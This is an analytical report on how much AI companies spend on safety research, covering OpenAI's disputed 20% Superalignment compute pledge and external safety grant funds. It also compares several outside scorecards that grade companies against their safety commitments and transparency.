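Safety research aims mainly to find out how AI systems could cause serious harm, or to make that harm less likely. Much of it also improves developers' products. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI named reinforcement learning from human feedback as one of its techniques for aligning AI, which means getting a system to do what people intend. This method, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, also made chatbots pleasant enough to use that companies could sell them.

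Take an imaginary company with a research budget of $1 billion. The last column adds up the shares from the top.

| Work | Spending | Share of budget so far |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of deception and loss of control, with no near-term use in a product | $20 million | 2% |
| Dangerous-capability tests and safeguards for new releases | $50 million | 7% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $80 million | 15% |
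| Making answers more accurate and reliable | $100 million | 25% |

The company could defend any of these totals, from 2% to 25%, without falsifying a single invoice.

Excluding all work that helps the product would be too strict, because a safeguard against weapons-making still protects people if customers like it. But the company would probably have paid for most of the fourth row anyway. Voluntary funding is likely to add the most in the first row, where competitors and the public get nearly all the benefit. The best solution is to publish the rows and let readers decide which ones count as safety research.

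### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

OpenAI made the promise twice in the announcement. In the opening paragraph, just after introducing the team, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it committed the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute.

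Less than a year later, OpenAI dissolved the team, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Goldman (2024), and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after the company announced Sutskever's departure, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share in the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but these people said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests.

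One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the team lost its only influential advocate. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

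Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or shares. But there were several, Leike complained under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. It later said in its defence that it had never promised the 20% to one team, which is compatible with what the sources said.

OpenAI made that defence after five senators asked, in a US Senate letter (2024), whether it planned to honour its promise. In its reply of 31 July 2024, OpenAI said it would continue to do so (BNN Bloomberg, 2024) and that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reproduced a similar statement that Altman posted the next day. The promise had changed since OpenAI first made it.

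| Version | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening, July 2023 | Computing power secured to date | "This effort", straight after a mention of the new team |
| Announcement, later paragraph, July 2023 | The same, over four years | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
| Letter to senators, July 2024 | Computing power OpenAI "had secured", over several years | AI safety across the company |
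| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

The 2023 text partly supports OpenAI's later reading, because it mentioned many teams. But OpenAI also wrote at the time that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could have kept its promise while adding very little. The later reading is hard to reconcile with a pledge about superintelligence.

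When the team was disbanded, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm so that they would not be isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may well have more effect on it, but they are much harder to count. A former employee estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that by August 2024 about 16 people at OpenAI were working on the safety of highly capable future systems, down from about 30.

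It is not yet certain whether OpenAI has broken its promise, because the four years run until July 2027. The company could in principle supply most of the computing power in the last few months, although that would be strange because it had hoped to solve the problem by then.

### How a fixed 20% shrinks

The words "secured to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, while the company went on buying chips, so the promise was much smaller than many readers probably assumed. If OpenAI's stock of computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the promised amount is 20% ÷ 2.5^*t* of the stock after *t* years.

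| Years after the promise | Total stock, with July 2023 as 1 | Promised amount as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 6.25 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 39.1 | 0.5% |

A promise of 20% of whatever the company had at the time would have been worth 39 times as much by the end.

The share over the four years depends on which of the team's guesses was right. If growth is smooth, the company's computing power over that period totals about 41.5 times its original yearly amount. Running a fifth of the original chips throughout would provide 0.8 times the original yearly amount, or 1.9% of the total. If the figure was instead 5% of the original chips each year, the share would be about 0.5%.

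The assumed growth rate of 2.5 may be too low. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the promised amount would be 0.25% of the stock after four years.

Even so, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips would have been an enormous resource for 25 people. The team published one notable paper in December 2023, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

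### Money for outside researchers

Companies have also paid for research elsewhere, mostly in far smaller amounts. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023 and holds a little over $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic partners such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

In its second group of grants, the fund awarded more than $5 million in total to 11 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025. Apollo Research received a grant for software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming, and Morgan State University received one for a comparison of how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. More than 100 teams had applied. The announcement came about a year after the call for proposals.

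The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which it says began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The total rose to £27 million in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. The announcement gives no separate figures for Anthropic, Amazon or Microsoft, so an assessor can credit them with taking part but not with a specific sum.

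Companies also run their own funding schemes. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on superhuman AI, including $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. Anthropic's fellowship programme, announced a year later, initially offered six months of funding at $2,100 a week, plus about $10,000 a month for research costs. That comes to roughly $115,000 a person, or $1.7 million for a group of 15. Part of this money is a recruitment cost, because the sponsor may later hire the people it trains.

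Announced funding grew in late 2026, though most of the new money is not in the form of conventional research grants. Nvidia pledged $250 million over five years for British research on the safety of AI agents, with Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London among the beneficiaries, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. The pledge consists of computing capacity, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports, so a university would still need other money to hire anyone to use it.

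Anthropic said in October that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which could be worth far more than every grant described here. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) lists possible uses ranging from donations to nonprofits to direct payments to particular groups of people, but none of the shares are reserved for safety research. Anthropic's separate $200 million commitment concerns disruption to jobs, and neither commitment should count as safety funding.

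### The proposal of one third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this to be comparable to spending on making systems more capable, and noted that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

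Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is about $49 million a day, so the Alignment Project's entire £27 million would have covered less than one day of it. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use of Claude. A third of that would be nearly $2 billion over six months.

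This comparison is rough because the $5.93 billion includes staff's everyday use of Claude, which isn't research, and leaves out researchers' pay. Anthropic's internal safety work may also be much larger than its outside grants. The company treats its computing power as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split among training, research and serving customers, so outsiders can't tell how close it comes to a third.

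There is a good argument for the proposal, since a company that spends heavily on making models more powerful creates much of the need for safety research. The exact fraction is harder to defend, because nobody has shown that a third is better than a fifth, and the field may not have enough experienced researchers to spend so much well. A fixed share also gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research. Under the broadest definition, the imaginary company above already spends $250 million and needs only $83 million more to reach a third, whereas under the narrowest it needs $313 million more. A smaller share with a strict definition would probably achieve more.

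### Counting papers and people

Companies seldom publish what they spend on safety research, so researchers have counted papers instead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them, or 12.5%, as work on safety or reliability. It finds that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use a product, such as bias.

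The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University had earlier put safety at about 2% of AI research worldwide. The two figures hardly conflict, because Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI at leading institutions and included reliability, while the Observatory counted all AI research. Quoting either figure without its denominator can make safety research look six times larger or smaller.

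*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) used a narrower definition, counting only papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. It found 80 such papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none covered how several AI systems behave together, and the researchers doubted that companies would gain much incentive to fill that gap. At least two of the AI Safety Fund's 2025 grants went to this subject, which is a point in favour of funding outside researchers.

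Paper counts have serious flaws as a measure of safety research. A short note counts as much as a project that used thousands of chips for months. Companies keep some safety work secret for good reasons, so one that publishes little may look worse than it is. A company can also raise its count by splitting one project into four papers.

Staff counts avoid some of these problems but rely more on guesswork. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, went through organisations one by one and estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on related work such as policy. The company figures are the weakest part of such estimates, because outsiders have to infer them from web pages, author lists and what former employees say. The count of 16 at OpenAI came from a former employee critical of the company. It may be right, but the company's own figure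 and the job descriptions behind it would be better evidence.

### Who chooses the questions

A sponsor can influence research by choosing what to fund, even without altering any results. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of models. This restriction is practical because outsiders can already use those versions, but it excludes models that a company so far uses only internally.

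At first the Meridian Institute, an outside body, administered the fund independently. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, so an association of AI developers now manages grants for research on its members' products. Its choices don't look timid so far; FAR.AI, for example, received money to measure the gap between attackers and safeguards. But the members would be less open to suspicion if someone else chose the grants.

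The Alignment Project has a better structure. A government institute runs it, and its advisory board is mostly academics, though one member works at Google DeepMind. A company that dislikes a finding can decline to fund the next round, but it can't easily punish the team that produced it.

Researchers also need the right to publish. In *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* (November 2026), OpenAI announced $2 million for a research network on AI and children. The teams control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Every company grant should have terms like these. They matter more when researchers depend on the sponsor for access to a model, because a company can end access far more quietly than it can cancel a grant.

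Philanthropic funding spares safety researchers from being paid directly by the companies they study, but it doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Redwood Research, which helped examine OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, has a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of such funding, perhaps $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. The amount is speculative until the shares have a price. If the money comes, many critics of AI companies will have salaries that depend on the value of those companies.

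The best evidence that sponsorship affects research findings comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). At that rate, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies also reached favourable conclusions 34% more often.

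The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were even somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. So competent researchers and sound methods may not be enough to prevent bias. Sponsors can still choose a weak treatment for comparison or emphasise whichever outcome looks best. Part of the gap may not come from bias, because companies have reason to fund trials of products that already look promising.

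It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A drug company nearly always wants to hear that its drug works, whereas an AI company may gain from an alarming result that makes its model look powerful or supports a law it favours. It is safest to assume that sponsorship biases findings towards whatever the sponsor wants at the time, so an assessor should consider what that is before reading the paper.

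### Making a promise checkable

A company that intends to keep a promise loses little by settling these points in advance.

| Point to settle | Wording an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars paid, chip-hours used or full-time staff, each reported separately |
| Base | A share of all research computing in each quarter, or a fixed amount stated as a number |
| Period | Start and end dates, with a minimum for every year |
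| Scope | A published list of the research that counts, with work that also improves the product on its own line |
| Recipient | A named team or fund, and what happens to the money or chips if it closes |
| Starting point | What the company spent on the same work in the year before the promise |
| Control | Who chooses the projects, and whether researchers can publish without approval |
| Proof | A yearly figure on a fixed date, which an auditor has checked against payment records or computing logs |
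| Shortfall | What the company will do if it misses the target, such as paying the difference to an outside fund |

Companies may object that competitors could learn their plans from such figures. Publishing a percentage and giving the totals only to the auditor would address most of that concern. Companies that sell shares to the public already disclose much about their costs. Figures in a document such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) deserve more trust than those in a blog post, because American securities law makes a company liable for seriously misleading statements in such filings.

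On these terms, OpenAI could have promised in 2023 to give the Superalignment team a fifth of the company's current chips until 4 July 2027 and let the team decide what to run on them. Each July, OpenAI would publish an audited count of the hours used. If it closed the team early, it would give the remaining hours to researchers outside the company.

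## Scoring companies against their promises

Few promises since 2023 have been precise enough to check, so outsiders who grade companies have had to write the criteria themselves. They usually split a promise into indicators, which are yes-or-no questions. They then collect public evidence, score each company on each indicator and, in the better schemes, show the company its scores before publishing them.

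### Turning a promise into questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest example. It grades all 16 companies that made the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It turns the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage quoted from the original text. The passage on model weights, for example, became three questions about whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to people whose jobs require it.

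Wang and colleagues wrote criteria for what counts as a yes on each indicator, because a quotation alone doesn't settle that. They revised the criteria when scorers disagreed. Some of their decisions were strict.

| Promise | Evidence that earned a point | Evidence that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Share information with government | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Testimony to Congress, or selling AI to government agencies |
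| Share information with other companies | Sharing that goes beyond what the public can read | Meta's published material about its models |
| Reward people who report weaknesses in AI systems | A reward scheme that names AI systems | Salesforce's scheme, which did not say that it covered them |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Google's and Inflection's accounts of what their teams can review and block | The name of a team, with nothing about its resources or authority |

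Other decisions were lenient. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on shared standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute. That point raised the average score without helping readers tell the companies apart.

The scorers used evidence published by 31 December 2024. They read each company's model cards, policies, research papers and blog posts, then ran a standard query through the search service Perplexity to find documents they had missed, and checked the results by hand. They accepted only what the company itself had published, excluding press reports, leaks and outside analysis. This rule is fair in one respect, since every company controls its own evidence. But it also allowed OpenAI to earn the point for advancing safety research even though Kahn had reported months earlier that its Superalignment team never got the promised computing power.

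The scorers also gave companies credit for a helpful step even when another of their practices worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. Two people who each answered yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the pairs, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team then discussed the other 117 pairs and settled on a score for each. Small gaps between companies mean very little, because each company had about seven disputed indicators on average, each worth 3.3 percentage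 points.

Letting companies respond before scores are published can catch some of these errors. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly grading of AI developers, sent companies their draft scores in 2023 and let them contest the results. This helps when scorers have overlooked a document buried on a website. It also favours companies with staff to spare for this work, so assessors should publish what changed at this stage and why.

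### How the White House signatories scored

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic had 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The average in the published version by Wang and colleagues is 52%.

The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September, at 69% against 45%. Both higher-scoring groups are mostly large developers of general-purpose models, for which the commitments were written, and they publish more about their models anyway. Neither gap therefore shows that membership or an early signature made a company more careful.

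The overall figure also depends on how the scorers weighted the promises. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outside researchers have two, so reporting counts three and a half times as much. If every promise had counted equally, Microsoft would have scored 74% and Google 72%, reversing their order.

The results for particular indicators are more useful than the totals to someone interested in documentation, security or research.

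| Indicator | Companies with a point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Reports its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Keeps weights in a secure environment | 4 |
| Limits access to weights | 3 |
| Runs an insider threat programme | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Advances AI safety research | 12 |
| Empowers trust and safety teams | 2 |

Every company describes its models' abilities, which helps sell them, but fewer than a third got the point for reporting safety evaluations. The 12 points for safety research aren't very informative. Apple received one, and the indicator doesn't distinguish a company that publishes a few papers from one that spends hundreds of millions of dollars.

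### What a zero means

The 16 companies averaged 17% on weight security, the lowest average for any commitment. Each company could earn three points, one per indicator. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other 11 companies earned none.

With so few points, one company can change the average considerably. The text of Wang and colleagues' paper lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, but some of the figures still give it all three points. Including those points would raise the average from 17% to 23% (11 of 48). An assessor who quotes the security average should use 17%, which matches the published abstract and the list of zeros.

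A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scores zero may still protect its weights. Readers can't tell from the average score whether companies lack protections or fail to disclose them. The average would be 17% if all 16 companies had all three protections but disclosed only one in six of them, and also if they had only one in six of the protections and disclosed every one.

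Google scored zero for insider threat detection, but the court papers on the Ding case, which the scorers' rules excluded, contain evidence that it monitored staff. Anthropic got no point for limiting access to weights. It announced its two-person rule in May 2025, after the cut-off date, and would probably earn the point today.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies have good reason to keep some of their defences secret, but point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators using only public documents. They scored companies on whether a protection existed, and a company can confirm that it has an insider threat programme without explaining how to evade it. The other companies could probably have disclosed this much at little risk.

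Some questions made little sense for some companies. Several of the 16 got zeros for weight security even though they largely do not develop models and so have few weights of their own to steal. By contrast, the scorers gave full marks for watermarking to companies that make no audio or image models, because they had nothing to watermark. This raised the average watermarking score to 92%, compared with about 84% for the eight companies that do make such models.

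Leaving out the questions that did not apply would have been better. A company with 11 points out of 30, including four for watermarking it never needed, would then have 7 out of 26, and its score would fall from 37% to 27%.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The White House commitments called for little detail about how companies build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for much more, with 100 yes-or-no indicators on a model's data, computing power, energy use, testing, distribution and effects on users. One indicator covers measures against the theft of weights, and another covers how the company divides its computing power among teams.

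The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 prepared their own transparency reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered the information with help from an AI agent and checked its findings by hand. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, shared the lowest score of 14. The average was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

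Much of the 17-point fall in a year comes from changes in the index. Four of the 13 companies were new in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives their scores as 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Even 49 isn't strictly comparable with the 2024 average of 58, because some companies scored in 2024 had dropped out.

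It is better to follow the nine companies that the researchers scored in both years.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 |
| Meta | −29 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| AI21 Labs | Down by less than 10 |
| Google | −6 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Amazon | −2 |
| Writer | Up |
| IBM | Up by at least 10 |

The median company on this list lost five or six points, wherever AI21 Labs falls. The researchers also rewrote the indicators in 2025, adding new subjects and requiring more useful answers to some of the old questions. The harder questions could easily explain a loss of that size even if companies disclosed as much as before.

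The new questions are less likely to explain the largest losses. If they lowered every company's score by six points, Mistral would still have lost 31 points for other reasons, Meta 23 and OpenAI 8. This adjustment is rough, because a new question about training data lowers some companies' scores more than others. But it gives fairly good reason to think that Mistral and Meta disclosed less, and weaker reason to think that OpenAI did. The evidence does not support the broader claim that the typical company became much more secretive.

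The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a transparency report also fell, from 74% to 30%. In 2024, companies had used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Mistral wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain much of its fall, though Anthropic also stopped writing one and lost only five points.

The clearest evidence of a real decline is a company withholding information it used to publish. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. The researchers could resolve much of the remaining doubt by scoring both years on only the questions that stayed the same.

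IBM's score of 95 means that it disclosed nearly everything the researchers asked about, including six items that no other company disclosed. A company can get a point for reporting that its training used a lot of energy, or that a test found a serious risk. The index therefore measures how much outsiders can learn about a model, and a dangerous model with thorough documentation could score well.

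### SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, examined what 12 of these frameworks commit the companies to do. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions.

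The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%. A bare mention earned 10%, partial treatment 25% and a moderately detailed commitment 50%. A phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". This scale captures differences that a yes-or-no question would miss, but it leaves more room for judgement, so two careful readers may well disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. SaferAI had other researchers check the scores and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780.

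Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. This is the greatest risk a company is willing to accept, which it might express as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These figures are low partly because SaferAI took its standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. The "peer ceiling", which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, is a better guide to what companies could do now. It was 54%, so a company could score triple the median by copying commitments its competitors have already made. The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest for governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median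 20%. Low governance scores are harder to excuse, because appointing a risk officer is easier than inventing a reliable way to measure an unfamiliar danger.

SaferAI graded only what the documents said, so a company could score well by writing a good framework and ignoring it, or score badly for a vague framework despite excellent practices. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn credit for a danger threshold set far too high.

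The ranking also leaves out at least six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that made the Seoul commitment but had published no framework for SaferAI to grade. Cohere came last with a weak framework, while Mistral avoided a low score because it had published none. A fairer table would list the missing companies at the bottom with a zero, since they missed the Seoul deadline.

The grades have also aged. SaferAI assessed the version of Anthropic's framework from May 2025, and Anthropic replaced it in February 2026.

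### The Future of Life Institute's index

The broadest of these assessments is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded each company from A to F in each area. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

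| Company | Average | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | No |
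| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

These rankings come from the institute's own table. An AFP news agency report, carried by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, swaps two companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. The same article also places DeepSeek just behind xAI, which is seventh. On 2 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition and no winter one.

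Letter grades make some small differences look larger. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. Z.ai and Alibaba are 0.01 points apart. Readers can't tell how much the seven experts disagreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential and lets each expert decide how to weight the indicators. Confidentiality may help experts grade frankly, but the institute could publish the range of grades for each company without naming the experts.

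Comparisons over time are more reliable here than in the Transparency Index, since 35 of the 37 indicators come from the previous edition. The two new ones cover military use of companies' models and companies' responses to serious incidents. Both belong to the "current harms" area, so a change in that area's grade may come from the new indicators. The experts also marked companies down for weakening their promises to pause development, a change that wouldn't show up in a simple count of published documents.

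The institute surveyed companies to fill gaps in the public evidence, for example about whistleblowing and outside tests. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine answered. Those five are also the top five in the ranking. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126.

The pattern has at least three possible causes. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. A company that answers also gives the experts evidence they could not otherwise see. Taking part is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores the survey loses credit directly. The institute could remove this last effect by dropping that indicator, and test the others by having some experts grade the companies without the survey answers.

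In a summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. That aim is legitimate, but one indicator records whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence from October 2025. A company could run careful tests and guard its weights well, yet disagree with that statement. SaferAI disclosed a different conflict of interest, having helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company it then ranked third.

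### Where the graders disagree

The assessments cover different sets of companies, but they share enough companies for a comparison. The Transparency Index column gives the average score of the group in which the researchers placed each company, except where it shows the company's own score.

| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
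|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle group, 36 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Middle group, 36 | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | Middle group, 36 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | Middle group, 36 | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | 18% | Not graded |
| IBM | 53% | 95 (own score) | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 (own score) | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Bottom group, 15 | No framework to grade | F |

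Anthropic's scores of 80% from Wang and colleagues and 34% from SaferAI are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for doing the minimum needed to show that it had taken a step, while SaferAI compared the company's written commitments with the practices of mature industries. Averaging the two scores into 57% would be meaningless. An assessor can compare companies within one column but not percentages across columns.

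The order of the companies is more consistent. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three assessments of safety promises and practices. Their order in the White House scores is the reverse of their order in the other two, but the White House scores differ by only one indicator, which is well within the scorers' disagreements.

Graders disagree about how Google DeepMind compares with Meta. SaferAI puts Meta ahead by 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. So does AI Lab Watch, which Stelling and colleagues quote as giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch also give credit for things outside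 the framework, such as safety research and model cards.

That explanation is reasonable, but SaferAI's one-point gap is too small to read much into. Each company's scores for identifying, analysing and treating risks add up to 70. Meta's lead comes entirely from governance, where it scored 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. A different judgement on one or two criteria could reverse the order. The Future of Life Institute also grades safety frameworks separately, under four headings that match SaferAI's, and gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks before that grading, so even these grades are for different documents from the ones SaferAI scored.

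xAI shows the difference between words and conduct more clearly. SaferAI gave it 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind, because its framework describes concrete ways in which a disaster could happen. The institute's experts gave xAI an F overall, and the report found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Someone who wants to know what xAI has promised should look at the first grade, and someone deciding whether to rely on the promise should give more weight to the second.

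IBM disclosed a great deal about its models to the Transparency Index, but a year earlier it had earned no points for red-teaming or model weight security when scored against the White House commitments. The scores differ because many of the index's questions concern data, energy and distribution, which the commitments barely mention. IBM may also have published more in the intervening year.

These published scores cannot be used to rank companies on staff vetting, even in combination. The White House indicators and the Transparency Index have no question about screening staff, and none of the Future of Life Institute's 37 headings mentions it. A high overall score is therefore not evidence that a company vets the people who can access its model weights.

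### What companies object to

Some companies have published their own accounts of how they kept the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected several of their claims. Meta counted publishing material about its models' abilities and limits as sharing information. The scorers counted it under public reporting instead, because they took the promise on information sharing to mean something beyond public disclosure. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could keep two promises with one document. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but had not said whether the scheme covered its AI systems, which it could clarify with a sentence on its website.

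In 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less progress on sharing information and public reporting. Her results broadly match the later scores, which makes both slightly more credible. However, she relied on companies' brief answers and the scorers relied on companies' documents, so the same omissions could have affected both.

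Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. A scorer can see from such a page exactly which claims to check, though the page does not prove that the company kept its commitments. Scorers would also no longer miss the right document, which is a common cause of undeserved zeros.

Mistral made a broader objection after coming last in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. It told AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing AI, since it publishes models that users can download and change. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he was very disappointed by Mistral's result and that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" without an answer to its survey, according to NDTV.

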